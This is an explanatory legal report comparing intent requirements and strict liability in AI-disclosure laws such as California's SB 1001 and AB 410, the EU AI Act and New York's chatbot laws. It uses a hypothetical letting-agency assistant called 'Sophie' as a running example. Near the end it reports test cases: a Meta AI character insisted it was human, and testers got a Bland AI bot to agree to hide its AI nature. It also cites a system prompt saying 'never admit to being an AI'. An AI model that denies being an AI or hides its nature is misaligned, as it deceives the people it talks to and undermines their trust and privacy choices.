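# Strict liability and intent requirements in AI-disclosure laws

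## What AI-disclosure laws require, and the range from intent to strict liability

AI-disclosure laws require those who put an AI system in front of the public to make clear that it is not human. California passed an early one in 2018, in response to concern about automated social-media accounts that sold things or tried to influence votes. Other American states and the European Union have since followed. The laws differ on whether the person who failed to disclose must have intended any harm. California's SB 1001 applies only to someone who intends to mislead, whereas under Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act the missing disclosure is itself the breach. An intent element requires that the person had a purpose specified in the law, such as misleading someone. Strict liability is towards the other end of the range and makes a person liable whatever they meant or knew, though some legal systems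 still allow a defence of reasonable care.

Suppose a letting agency uses an AI assistant to answer emails about flats. The assistant signs itself "Sophie" and never mentions that it is an AI. A software company built it on another firm's language model, and the agency pays a monthly fee to use it. Everything it writes about the flats is accurate. Several hundred flat-hunters correspond with it, and many assume Sophie is a human employee of the agency. What would a prosecutor have to prove?

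The missing notice is the easy part, since the emails are there to read. The hard part is whatever else the rule demands about the manager who set the assistant up. Running from the most demanding rule to the least:

1. Purpose: the manager wanted flat-hunters to take the assistant for a person. She asked the software company for a woman's first name because she thought people would answer a woman sooner than a machine.
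2. Knowledge: she had no such wish, and "Sophie" was the software's default. But she has read replies hoping that Sophie had a nice weekend, so she knows that people are mistaken, and she leaves things as they are.
3. Recklessness: she saw a real risk that some people would be misled and went ahead without looking into it.
4. Negligence: the thought never crossed her mind, though it would have crossed the mind of a reasonably careful letting agent. Statutes often express this as "should have known", and "has reason to know" comes close to it.
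5. Strict liability with a due-diligence defence: the prosecutor proves that the emails went out without a notice, and need prove nothing about the manager. The agency can still escape by proving that it took all reasonable care. Perhaps it had put a notice in the email template and checked it every month, and a software update stripped it out overnight.
6. Absolute liability: the update stripped out the notice overnight, the agency had done everything right, and it loses anyway.

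Either of the last two kinds of rule creates a no-intent duty, meaning the agency breaches it by failing to disclose, regardless of intent.

Strict liability with a due-diligence defence differs less from negligence than the names suggest, because a careful agency avoids liability under both. The difference is that the agency must prove it was careful, whereas under negligence the other side must prove it was careless. This matters a good deal when the evidence of care (test logs, templates, correspondence with the software company) is in the agency's own files.

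Negligence is also easy to confuse with the reasonable-person test that some disclosure laws use. Negligence depends on what a careful agency would have noticed, while the reasonable-person test depends on whether an ordinary flat-hunter reading these emails would believe that a human wrote them. A court can apply the reasonable-person test without learning anything about the manager.

### Strict and absolute liability in *R v Sault Ste. Marie*

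The classic statement of the line between strict and absolute liability comes from *R v Sault Ste. Marie*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1978. The prosecution arose from the disposal of the city's refuse, which the city had contracted out. The Ontario statute made it an offence to discharge, cause or permit the pollution of water, and it contained no word such as "knowingly" or "wilfully". For offences like that, courts had tended either to require the prosecution to prove a guilty mind in full or to allow the defendant no defence at all.

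The court put a category between them, which it called strict liability. The prosecution must prove the forbidden act beyond reasonable doubt. The defendant can then avoid conviction by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it took all reasonable care. It can do this by showing that it reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent (the agency reasonably thought the notice was going out), or that it took all reasonable steps to prevent what happened. Strict liability became the default for offences that protect public welfare, as opposed to crimes in the full sense. Absolute liability remained possible only where the legislature had made clear that guilt follows from the act alone. Strantz, in *Beyond R. v. Sault Ste. Marie*, also describes strict liability as a middle ground.

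The reasoning applies fairly directly to disclosure. The court accepted that prosecutors can hardly ever prove wrongful intention in regulatory cases, least of all against a large company, and that the defendant is usually the only one who knows what precautions it took. These points support dropping the intent requirement, but they did not persuade the court that the defence of reasonable care should be removed too. Nobody had shown that absolute liability makes people more careful, and someone who already takes every reasonable precaution has little reason to add another if it will not count as a defence. It was also doubtful that absolute liability would save court time, because judges hear evidence of care at sentencing anyway.

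Americans often call both kinds of liability "strict", as some Canadian judges did before 1978. So an American critic who says a disclosure law imposes "strict liability" may mean that the law doesn't require intent, or that it allows no defence at all. The second complaint is much more serious, and a legislature can answer it by adding a due-diligence defence without requiring intent.

### Four drafting choices

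A drafter has to settle more than the mental state, and people who say they are arguing about intent are often arguing about something else. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) analyses one example, a bill to replace SB 1001, and sets out the bill with proposed amendments. The bill's sponsor, the National AI Youth Council, criticised the existing law's "outdated intent-based standard" but asked for disclosure "in all contexts", mentioning health care and customer service. SB 1001 does not cover most of health care because it applies only to sales and votes, and deleting the word "intent" would not have changed that.

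Lawmakers writing an AI-disclosure law make at least four choices: the mental state required for a violation, the conversations the law covers, the trigger for disclosure, and the sanction.

AB 410's main duty had no intent element. A person using a bot would have had to ensure that it disclosed that it was a bot. The bill covered online conversation generally, not only sales and votes, but it had two limits. It applied only to bots that communicate autonomously, so it probably would not have covered an agency whose staff read and approved each of Sophie's emails. It also applied only to bots that a reasonable person could believe to be human, which excluded cartoon characters in video games.

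The bill required the bot to disclose that it was a bot when it first communicated with someone, and to answer truthfully if anyone later asked. Other laws require reminders at set intervals. New York's first law on companion chatbots (systems that simulate a continuing relationship with the user) took effect in November 2025. It requires notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues, according to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) found proposals for reminders as often as every thirty minutes. What triggers the duty can matter more to the letting agency than the mental state the law requires. If the duty arises only when somebody asks, and no flat-hunter asks Sophie whether she is real, the agency has not broken the law,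 even if liability is strict and the manager intended to deceive.

AB 410 proposed a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation. SB 1001 had no enforcement clause of its own, and the committee's amendments supplied one. AB 410 did not define a violation. If a court counted each correspondent as a separate violation, the agency would owe $300,000 for three hundred flat-hunters.

Because these choices are separate, a law can drop intent and stay narrow. New York's companion law requires notice whether or not anyone wishes to deceive, but it covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship, which excludes an assistant that arranges flat viewings. A law can also require intent and apply broadly. Alongside its duty to disclose, AB 410 had a clause against "attempting to mislead a person" about being a bot, in conversations on any subject. Attempting something ordinarily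 implies intending it, although the amended wording oddly made the bot the one attempting to mislead. Oakland Privacy, a group that opposed the bill, was open to a similar combination. It wanted the law to stay focused on malicious bots but would have considered adding more kinds of deception to the list.

Companion-chatbot laws in other states show how scope can limit a disclosure requirement. In a September 2026 count, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) found that all twelve laws require clear and conspicuous disclosure. All except Hawaii's make exceptions for bots that serve business purposes, so those eleven would most likely not apply to the letting agency. Hawaii's probably wouldn't either, because it is not among the five laws whose definitions extend to any bot that simulates human conversation. However, the Future of Privacy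 Forum points out that a customer-service bot may also answer general questions, and that many bills leave unclear when it stops being a customer-service bot. An exception is therefore less certain to cover an assistant that will discuss a flat-hunter's divorce than one that can only book viewings.

A single law can require different mental states for different elements, so it matters what a knowledge requirement applies to. Most of the companion laws require extra protection for children where the provider "knows, or has reason to know" that the user is a minor, as Tobey and colleagues report. This phrase concerns the user's age and does not make the general duty to disclose depend on knowledge. New York's second chatbot law, which the governor signed in October 2026, forbids chatbots to pretend to be human with users under eighteen, among other things. According to Sheppard's *New York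 Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026), the ban applies when the operator has actual knowledge that the user is a minor. It can apply even if the operator does not intend to deceive the child.

### Who brings the case, and against whom

So far, this report has used "prosecutor" loosely for anyone who brings a case. In a criminal case, the state seeks a conviction, must normally prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and may obtain a fine or imprisonment. In a civil-penalty case, a public authority seeks money or an injunction, usually under a lower standard of proof and without giving a losing defendant a criminal record. In a private suit, the flat-hunter herself sues, and she may have to show what she lost by believing Sophie was a real person.

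American chatbot laws rely mostly on civil enforcement. AB 410 would have let California's attorney general and local public lawyers sue, and New York's second law provides for penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, also allows private suits. Criminal penalties are rarer, though the Future of Privacy Forum noted a Tennessee proposal to attach them to certain chatbot behaviour. This difference affects how well the reasoning in *Sault Ste. Marie* applies to these laws. That Canadian case concerned an offence punishable by heavy fines and, on a second conviction, imprisonment, and the court objected to absolute liability partly because convicting the blameless is unjust. The objection is weaker against a $1,000 civil penalty, but it still has some force because penalties add up.

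The other question is who owes the duty. A provider develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name; in the letting case that is the software company. A deployer puts the system to use and decides what it is used for, which is the agency's role. State chatbot laws generally place the duty on the deployer, under the name "operator". Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, put it that an organisation which makes the bot available to users is responsible for compliance, whoever supplied the model underneath. Article 50(1) instead addresses the provider, who must design the system so that people learn what they are dealing with. (American commentary muddies this by sometimes calling operators "providers".)

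An intent element is hard to apply when responsibility is divided between two firms. Suppose the software company chose "Sophie" as the default because human names get more replies, and the agency never thought about the name. The software company had the purpose, but the agency used the name, so a rule that punishes only a deployer who means to mislead may reach neither. A duty that doesn't require intent avoids this problem, but it still has to fall on someone who could have prevented the breach. *Sault Ste. Marie* also offers a workable approach to this. The city could not escape liability merely because a contractor did the dumping. Its liability depended on whether it could and should have controlled the activity where the pollution occurred. A householder who simply paid to have rubbish collected would not be liable. The agency is more like the city if it can edit the email template,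 and less so if the software company has locked it.

### The laws in order, to December 2026

Counts of states with these laws depend on which laws are included. Eichen and Leong counted eleven states in June 2026, when a Hawaii bill was awaiting signature. Hawaii's governor then signed it, bringing the total to the twelve that Tobey and colleagues counted on 1 September. In late August, Gluck and Fryc (2026), in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*, listed enacted laws in fifteen states because they included chatbot laws of every kind and also counted Maine, New Hampshire and Utah. California and New York have since enacted further chatbot laws, as Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* reported, but both states were already on the lists. The best-supported figures for December 2026 are therefore still twelve on the narrower count and fifteen on the wider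 one. Michigan, whose bill had passed one chamber by the November edition of the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), could add to these figures.

- 2018: California passes SB 1001, on bots that deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote.
- 2024: Utah passes a law on disclosing generative AI to consumers.
- 2025: Utah revises its disclosure rules and adds HB 452, on mental-health chatbots.
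- 2025: Maine passes LD 1727, on chatbots that could mislead a reasonable consumer.
- November 2025: New York's first companion-chatbot law takes effect.
- 2026: state chatbot laws spread, from eleven states in June to twelve by September; nine of the twelve laws take effect only in 2027.
- 2 August 2026: the EU's duty under Article 50(1) begins to apply.
- 28 October 2026: New York's governor signs the state's second companion-chatbot law, in force from 1 January 2027.

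## The case for requiring intent to deceive

California's SB 1001 is the best-known disclosure law with an intent element, and it is narrower than most descriptions of it. The core is one sentence in section 17941 of the Business and Professions Code. Under the text in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), a person breaks the law only if all of these are true:

1. The person uses a bot, meaning an automated online account whose posts and actions are all, or substantially all, the work of software.
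2. The person intends to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity.
3. The purpose of misleading them is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication.
4. The aim is to bring about a purchase or sale of goods or services, or to influence a vote in an election.
5. The person has not disclosed that it is a bot. A disclosure protects the person if it is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with.

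The law probably wouldn't cover the letting agency's assistant, Sophie, so a court would not need to consider the manager's intent. It applies to communication on public-facing websites and applications, which may not include private emails. A tenancy is also an interest in land, so a court might not treat it as "goods or services". Suppose instead that the agency moves Sophie to a chat window on its public website, where it also sells flat-hunters a $40 credit check.

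The worst manager on the earlier list intends flat-hunters to mistake Sophie for a person. If she does this to sell credit checks, but everything Sophie tells people about the flats and the credit check is true, the third element is missing. On the most natural reading, the agency has then broken no rule.

The law covers the kind of case in which Sophie tells each flat-hunter that two other people have paid for a credit check on the same flat that morning, and the manager knows that nobody has. The manager is then deceiving people about the content of the communication, and the human persona helps because the claim sounds like something a colleague with the diary open would know.

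The legislative history supports this reading. The bill analyses in the California Legislature's *SB 1001* (2018) restate the offence as misleading someone about the account's bot identity *in order to* deceive them about the content, and they connect it to commercial and political fraud. A prosecutor could reply that the speaker's identity is part of the content. That argument works if Sophie writes "I've been letting flats here for six years", which is a false statement, but it works less well if the bot only gives the name Sophie. If hiding a bot's nature already counted as deception about content, the third element would add nothing to the second, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant.

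Lawyers have often described the law without its third element. *Siri*, a client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, quoted the full text but summarised the offence as intending to mislead people about a bot's identity for commercial purposes or to influence a vote. *I Am Robot* (2019), a note from another firm, Perkins Coie, told affected companies that they would need to disclose their bots to comply. A company that followed this advice would disclose more than the law requires.

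It is also unclear whether the law applies only to large platforms. *A Lack of Closure on Bot Disclosure*, a litigator's article for the Association of Business Trial Lawyers, interprets the law as covering only bots on social media platforms with ten million or more users, which would exclude the agency's own website. The text doesn't clearly support that reading. The threshold of ten million monthly American visitors is part of the definition of "online platform", a term that the sentence creating the offence never uses. The term appears in a clause saying that the law imposes no duty on the platforms' service providers, and Perkins Coie took the threshold to limit only that exemption. The drafting history explains the confusion. Until August 2018, the bill defined a bot as an account "on an online platform". The August amendments added the threshold and deleted those words.

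### How California narrowed the bill

SB 1001 began in February 2018 as a placeholder about returning wine to sellers. In March its author, Senator Robert Hertzberg, replaced the text with a bill on bots sponsored by the advocacy group Common Sense Kids Action. The bill then changed four times.

| Version (2018) | Mental state | Conversations covered | Duties on platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | "Intention of misleading", without saying about what | Any online | Large platforms must investigate reported bots within 72 hours |
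| 26 April | Intention of misleading about artificial identity, presumed unless the person discloses | Any online, except with a business's customers who had opted in | Same |
| 25 May | Same intention, but no presumption against those who stay silent; disclosure now creates a presumption of innocence | Same | Same, for platforms of any size |
| 21 June | Intent to mislead about identity, for the purpose of knowingly deceiving about content | Sales and votes | None |
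| 24 August | Same | Same, with a new definition of "bot" | None |

The April version came close to a no-intent duty. It presumed that anyone who failed to disclose intended to mislead, and it mentioned no way to displace the presumption other than disclosure. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018) had praised the March bill as "fairly narrow" because it reached only people who meant to mislead, but found the intent phrase too vague to enforce without clarification. The committee therefore proposed the presumption, which removed most of the intent element it had valued.

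The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the main civil-liberties opponent, objected to the March bill in a letter of 12 April (EFF 2018). On 21 May it asked Hertzberg to withdraw the amended bill, which it called an "across the board" labelling mandate (EFF 2018). This was a fair description, given the April presumption.

EFF started from the premise that a bot usually carries the speech of whoever programmed it. Its examples included an account that tweeted poetry without disclosing that it was automated, and a joke bot that drew argumentative people into debates with it. Some of these projects fail if the bot is labeled, because the audience's uncertainty is part of the work. In Techdirt's *California's War On 'Bots' Could Be A Steep Uphill Climb* (2018), EFF technologist Gillula said the original bill would have outlawed Olivia Taters, a harmless chatbot, merely because it had no clear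 label.

Much of EFF's opposition had little to do with intent. The bill required platforms to decide within 72 hours whether to label or remove an account that users had reported. EFF compared this with American copyright law, under which platforms tend to remove material as soon as somebody complains, and predicted that trolls would report their opponents as bots. A label could also hurt a human speaker, since it was meant to make readers discount what the account said. EFF also warned that the state could hardly enforce a labelling rule without unmasking anonymous people. The June amendments deleted the platform duties, and that change would have answered many of these complaints whatever mental state the bill required.

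EFF's deepest objection, made in a post that May, was that "talking to a bot that you think is a human" is not enough of a harm to justify a government mandate. EFF said it did not oppose all labelling. When someone uses thousands of bots to make a candidate look popular, the harm is the fake consensus, and the hidden identity is a means to it. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to want both of SB 1001's mental elements, because the second ties the disguise to a further wrong. The second element will seem arbitrary to someone who thinks that people are wronged by being fooled about whom they are talking to.

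The June version gave EFF most of what it wanted. Hertzberg said he had narrowed the bill, according to CapRadio's *Bot Bill Moves Ahead In California Legislature But Not Without Opposition* (2018), and the business and technology coalition dropped its opposition, according to a committee analysis. After Governor Jerry Brown signed the bill on 28 September, EFF called the result "a crucial victory" and a likely model for other states. The law took effect on 1 July 2019.

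The intent element alone did not protect the poetry bots. The March bill already required an "intention of misleading", and EFF opposed it anyway. An artist who wants readers to wonder whether a poet is human does intend, in a plain sense, to mislead some of them about the bot's identity. The requirement of a further deception about content, along with the limit to sales and votes, protected the artist. A law that adopted only SB 1001's first mental element would give artists much less protection than the law EFF endorsed.

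The narrowing also removed cases where even EFF thought disclosure might make sense. Its May post gave the example of Google Duplex, an assistant that had just phoned a hair salon in a demonstration and booked an appointment, using human-sounding "ums". SB 1001 as enacted would very probably not have covered the call, because it did not take place on a public-facing website or application and required no lie about the appointment.

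### Why require a guilty mind at all?

The argument for requiring intent long predates AI, and its best-known American statement is *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Joseph Morissette, a scrap dealer in Michigan, found rusting bomb casings on an Air Force practice range. He took about three tons of them in broad daylight and sold the metal for $84. The government prosecuted him for knowingly converting its property. He said he had believed the casings were abandoned, but the trial judge told the jury that this was no defence. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the link between crime and intention was "no provincial or transient notion". He reasoned that when a statute covers an old and serious offence such as theft but doesn't mention intent, courts should not infer that the legislature meant to punish people who took property innocently.

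Supporters of an intent requirement can argue that a disclosure law should distinguish deliberate deception from carelessness. Two letting agencies might send identical unlabelled messages, one because its manager wants to fool people and the other because its manager has never looked at the default settings. Most of us would blame the first manager and send the second a reminder. A law that treats both agencies as having deceived their customers ignores this difference. Such a finding is damaging, so a court should have proof of deception before making it.

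An intent requirement also gives people fair notice, since they generally know whether they are trying to deceive someone. The ABTL article points out that SB 1001 leaves it unclear whether an account counts as a bot when software asks the first few questions and an employee then takes over. A manager who doesn't intend to deceive anyone needs to know the answer only if the law requires disclosure regardless of intent.

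Without an intent requirement, some people would also stop speaking. People who run joke bots usually have no lawyer and earn nothing from the bots. If a mistake about how conspicuous the label must be could cost them $1,000, the sensible response is to shut the bot down, and nobody will measure the speech lost. The effect on political speech is more serious. Suppose a citizen runs a bot criticising a local official, who then stands for re-election. The bot's criticism has become speech that may influence a vote, even though the citizen has changed nothing. With an intent requirement, liability would depend on what the citizen was trying to do.

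This is a good argument, but several parts of it prove less than they seem to. In *Morissette*, Jackson accepted that legislatures could dispense with intent for public-welfare offences, such as selling adulterated food, where penalties are commonly small and a conviction does little damage to a person's reputation. A civil penalty for leaving out a notice looks more like those offences than like theft. The argument for requiring intent is much stronger when a disclosure law threatens prison or brands the violator a deceiver.

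*Morissette* also required a less demanding mental state than SB 1001 does. The defendant did not know that the casings still belonged to someone. If he had known, he would have been guilty, however innocent his reasons for wanting the metal. The case therefore supports requiring knowledge, but it offers little support for requiring a purpose to mislead, let alone two layers of purpose.

The risk of punishing accidents is a weak reason to require intent, because a due-diligence defence protects an agency whose disclosure disappeared in an overnight software update. The need for fair notice of what the law requires is only a moderate reason, because a rule requiring a disclosure at the top of the chat is about as easy to follow as a rule against trying to mislead anyone, and the Senate committee found the second kind of wording unclear.

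Objections based on jokes, art and anonymous political speech are harder to answer. A defence of reasonable care doesn't help a poet who chose not to disclose. To protect her, the law needs either an intent requirement that excuses harmless deception or a scope that excludes poetry, and SB 1001 has both.

An intent requirement also harms some speakers, which its defenders rarely mention. EFF feared that enforcement would unmask anonymous people. Any disclosure law requires investigators to find out who runs the bot, but an intent requirement also makes them find out what that person was thinking, which means reading their messages. Fewer people will be investigated, but those who are will lose more privacy.

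### Actual knowledge as a weaker requirement

In the related field of advertising, New York requires actual knowledge, which is a less demanding standard than intent to deceive. Its law on synthetic performers, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 11 December 2025, took effect on 9 June 2026. A synthetic performer is a digital figure, made with generative AI or other software, that is meant to look like a human performer but isn't recognisable as any real one. Anyone who produces or creates an advertisement must conspicuously disclose a synthetic performer in it if they actually know it is there. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts audio advertisements, and advertisements for films, games and similar works that use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work itself.

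A prosecutor in New York must show that the advertiser actually knew the performer was synthetic, but not that it intended to deceive anyone. An invoice from the company that generated the model's face would be strong evidence of that knowledge. An advertiser who honestly believed the face was a real actor's is not liable, even if a careful person would have asked. This protects advertisers who make honest mistakes, but it also gives advertisers a reason not to ask their suppliers too many questions.

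The same requirement would have almost no effect in a chatbot law. An advertiser may not know that a face is synthetic, but the letting agency always knows that Sophie is software, because it pays for it. The requirement would distinguish between deployers only if it meant knowing that the notice is missing or that flat-hunters are mistaking Sophie for a person.

Either version would be a real alternative to SB 1001. The first would excuse the agency until it learns that the software update removed the notice. The second would cover the manager who reads replies asking about Sophie's weekend and does nothing. Both would follow *Morissette* more closely than California's double-purpose requirement does. Neither would help the poet, who knows that her bot has no label and that readers are taking it for a person.

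### The enforcement record of SB 1001

SB 1001 took effect in July 2019. More than seven years later, in December 2026, there is still no publicly known action under it by California's attorney general or a local prosecutor, and no reported court decision applies it. Some enforcement could have left no public trace, such as warning letters, private settlements or unreported trial court filings.

Davis Wright Tremaine predicted in 2018 that the words "intent" and "knowingly" would make violations harder to prove. They surely do, but when people run the bot, the evidence of intent can be quite good.

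An operator's instructions to a language model can show intent to deceive. The operator usually gives these in a system prompt, a standing set of directions that the model receives before any customer writes to it. If the prompt includes "never admit to being an AI", the operator will struggle to give an innocent explanation. Persona settings, such as a surname, a stock photograph, an invented childhood or a delay that imitates typing, are weaker evidence because each can have another explanation. A pause, for example, can make a conversation easier to follow as well as make a machine sound human. When Google demonstrated Duplex, critics heard its "ums" as a trick, while the company said that it was designing the product with disclosure built in.

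Internal messages are often better evidence. Suppose the agency ran Sophie for a month with a notice and a month without, found that it sold more credit checks without the notice, and dropped it for that reason. An email recording that decision would show that the manager knew the notice reduced sales and preferred customers not to see it. A well-known example of such evidence comes from the Russian influence campaign that helped prompt SB 1001. The February 2018 US indictment quoted one of the accused telling a relative that Americans had believed her posts were written by their own people. Humans wrote those posts, but a bot operator could easily send a similar email.

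Complaints are better evidence of knowledge than of intent. If forty flat-hunters wrote to say they felt tricked and the agency filed the letters away, it knew about the problem from the first letter onwards. That would satisfy a knowledge requirement. SB 1001 requires intent, and the letters only support an inference that the agency wanted people to be deceived, which it can rebut by saying it failed to act out of laziness.

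None of this yet proves the third element. For that a prosecutor has to compare what Sophie told people with what the agency knew. The booking system shows no other applicants on the morning when Sophie mentioned two, and the manager wrote the line herself. If the marketing department wrote the persona and someone in sales supplied the false claim, there is also a problem of attribution, the legal step of treating a state of mind as the company's own. American courts have been more willing to pool what several employees knew than to pool what they intended. (All of this assumes that some human chose the deception, which is less safe to assume about an autonomous agent.)

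Intent can be proved, but proving it requires an investigation, because the operator holds nearly all of the evidence and the people best placed to complain don't know they were fooled. Somebody with the power to demand documents has to want to use it, and SB 1001 has no enforcement clause, so nobody is clearly responsible for doing so. The ABTL article said that courts would probably not let private people sue under the law directly, since nothing in its history suggests that the legislature meant them to. Legislative staff estimated that enforcement would cost the state's Department of Justice "tens of thousands of dollars", which the article calculated to be less than the cost of one full-time lawyer for a year.

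Both law firms expected enforcement to come through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows public lawyers to seek up to $2,500 per violation. The agency could then face $750,000 in penalties over 300 flat-hunters. A private person can sue under the same law only after losing money or property. However, the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that the law covers unlawful business acts and practices and misleading advertising. A volunteer who runs bots for a candidate may not be engaged in business, so enforcement through this law may miss much of the political half of SB 1001.

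Prosecutors have easier laws to use than the commercial half of SB 1001. California's False Advertising Law prohibits misleading statements made to sell things, and it applies to sellers who knew *or should have known* that a statement was misleading. Its penalties include up to six months in jail. If Sophie invents rival applicants to sell credit checks, a prosecutor can charge the agency under that law without proving that Sophie is a bot, that the manager wanted to hide it, or that she hid it in order to deceive. Prosecutors seem to have little reason to choose SB 1001 instead. In 2019, the ABTL article questioned whether SB 1001 would ever amount to more than an additional "obligation not to defraud".

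The Devumi case fits this explanation. The company, the legislature's leading example of commercial abuse, had some 3.5 million automated accounts and sold fake followers to more than 200,000 customers. New York's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission both settled with it in 2019 under general laws against deception, and the Commission does not have to prove intent to deceive. Devumi had closed before SB 1001 took effect, so California never had a chance to use its new law against the company. But the case shows that authorities could deal with a large seller of bots without a bot law.

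The lack of cases might even reflect some success. Companies whose lawyers told them to label every bot could easily comply, and those that did would never appear in an enforcement record. Nobody seems to have measured how many companies complied this way.

If intent had been the main obstacle, we would expect to find failed cases, such as a complaint that a judge dismissed because it did not allege a purpose to deceive. No such case is publicly known either. Prosecutors do drop weak cases before filing, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that few people tried to use the law and that its drafting gave them little reason to. Opponents of intent requirements therefore can't treat the record of SB 1001 as a fair test of the idea. Defenders have a harder problem, because they argued mainly that an intent rule would identify the people who deserve punishment, and there is no publicly known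 case of California's rule doing so in seven years.

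## The case for making undisclosed AI interaction unlawful in itself

Supporters of a no-intent duty base their case on the interests of the person talking to the AI. Assembly Member Lori Wilson, who wrote California's AB 410, said that Californians have a right to know "who—or what—they are interacting with online". On this view, a flat-hunter has an interest in knowing that Sophie is software, even if everything Sophie writes is true and whatever the manager's reasons for leaving out the notice.

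Suppose a flat-hunter with a poor credit record writes Sophie a long email explaining that her ex-husband ran up the debts, hoping that a sympathetic person in the office will put in a word for her. Nobody has lied to her, but she has shared private details because she believed she was writing to a person. Had she known otherwise, she might have asked for a phone number instead. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe the purpose of the EU rule similarly, saying that people who know they are dealing with an AI can decide how far to trust it and avoid relying on it too much. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the privacy argument that people who think of a chatbot as human-like become less careful about what they tell it.

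This partly answers the Electronic Frontier Foundation's claim that mistaking a bot for a person is not enough of a harm. Another flat-hunter who only wants to know whether the landlord accepts cats loses nothing by thinking that Sophie is human. Because no agency can tell the two flat-hunters apart in advance, a notice would have to go to everyone. Supporters therefore have to show that the mistake matters often enough to justify this, though not that it harms everyone who makes it. The privacy argument is weaker than it looks. People also confide in chatbots they know are chatbots, so a notice would prevent only some confidences.

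Practical arguments also support such a rule. An investigator who suspects a breach can write to Sophie and read the reply, without asking a court for the agency's internal messages. It is also far easier for the agency to give the notice than for several hundred flat-hunters to each work out what Sophie is. The Assembly committee thought an opening notice relatively simple to program, because the bot can give it before the user has typed anything.

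A breach can still be hard to prove, however. A missing notice is a breach only if the writer is a machine, and outsiders often can't tell. The letting agency's software invoices would show whether it used one, but an investigator looking at an anonymous social-media account may not know whose invoices to ask for.

### AB 410

Wilson introduced AB 410 on 4 February 2025. Her first version deleted everything in SB 1001's main sentence from "with the intent to mislead" to "a vote in an election". The remaining text made it unlawful to use a bot to communicate online with anyone in California without disclosing it. Because the mental elements and the limit to sales and votes were in the same passage, one deletion removed them all, and it became easy to discuss them as a single defect.

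Amendments in March and April replaced that version with specific duties. In the text of 3 April, a person who uses a bot to communicate autonomously must ensure that the bot:

1. discloses, when it first communicates with someone, that it is a bot and not a human being;
2. answers truthfully if that person later asks whether it is a bot or a human;
3. refrains from attempting to mislead anyone about being a bot.

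The March version had placed these duties on the bot itself. Oakland Privacy objected that the bill's definitions seemed to hint at personhood for AI, and the April amendments made clear that the person using the bot is liable.

The April text also appears to have restored SB 1001's original offence. Judging by the lettering, the old sentence, including its intent requirement, is subdivision (a), and the new duties follow in subdivision (b). If so, the bill would have mostly added to SB 1001 rather than replacing it. An agency whose staff approved each of Sophie's messages would have escaped the new duties but might still have committed the old offence if it intended to deceive people.

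This arrangement left a possible loophole, because subdivision (a) says that a person who discloses the bot is not liable "under this section", and the new duties were in the same section. An agency whose bot gave notice at the start and later claimed to be human could have argued that the notice protected it from liability. A court would probably have rejected that argument, since it would make the duty to answer truthfully almost pointless. Replacing "section" with "subdivision" would have avoided the problem.

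Bots should have to answer truthfully when asked if they are AI, even after an opening notice, because the notice doesn't correct a later false answer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 410 drew on tests by the magazine WIRED. In 2024 Meta was offering AI characters modelled on celebrities, with a line under each character's picture identifying it as AI and a disclaimer that AI had generated the messages. When WIRED asked one of them, a chef called Max, whether he was an AI, he replied that he was "the real deal, baby", and he kept this up when pressed. A user who had overlooked the label, or had begun to doubt it, would have come away more certain that Max was human.

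WIRED also tested a customer-service bot from Bland AI in a mock call from a dermatology office. According to the Assembly committee, the bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but testers easily persuaded it to agree that the patient would never know.

The Bland AI test supports a duty to answer truthfully, but it also shows why strict liability is harder to justify for a bot's answers than for its opening notice. The letting agency can check that its email template contains a notice, but it can't check in advance how Sophie will answer every possible phrasing of "are you real?" The Assembly committee pointed to adversarial testing, including a method from researchers at MIT that automatically generates large numbers of trick questions. Such testing finds many failures but doesn't guarantee that none are left. AB 410 used the word "ensure" and contained no due-diligence defence.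 On the plain wording, the agency would have broken the law if a flat-hunter's odd phrasing produced a denial, even if it had tested ten thousand versions of the question and received an honest answer each time.

A drafter could respond by keeping strict liability for the opening notice and allowing a due-diligence defence for the answers. Liability would still not depend on intent, and the agency would have to show its testing records to use that defence.

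The ban on "attempting to mislead" has a different problem, which is that attempting implies an intention, yet the bill made the bot the one attempting. A court might have asked only whether the bot's messages were likely to mislead, which would make the word "attempting" redundant. Or it might have looked for the purpose of whoever configured the bot, and the prosecutor would again have needed evidence of intent, such as the manager's emails. The bill would have worked better if it had barred the bot from stating or implying that it is human.

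AB 410 advanced easily until it reached the Senate Appropriations Committee. It passed its two Assembly committees 12 to 1 and 14 to 0, the full Assembly 77 to 2, and the Senate Judiciary Committee 13 to 0. Microsoft supported it. Oakland Privacy dropped its opposition at the first hearing, and by July the Judiciary Committee knew of no opponents. On 18 August 2025 the Appropriations Committee moved the bill to its suspense file, where it holds bills that would cost the state money and decides on them together. On 29 August the committee held the bill there, which ended its progress.

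The committee recorded no reason. The cost figures in its analysis seem modest. California's Department of Justice expected no significant impact from AB 410 alone, though it warned that the costs of many such bills would add up. The cost to the courts was unknown but potentially significant, at about $10,500 in staff time for an eight-hour court day. Assembly analysts had estimated that enforcement would cost at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year if the attorney general chose to bring cases. These figures don't show whether senators objected to dropping the intent requirement, but the lopsided votes suggest that few legislators did.

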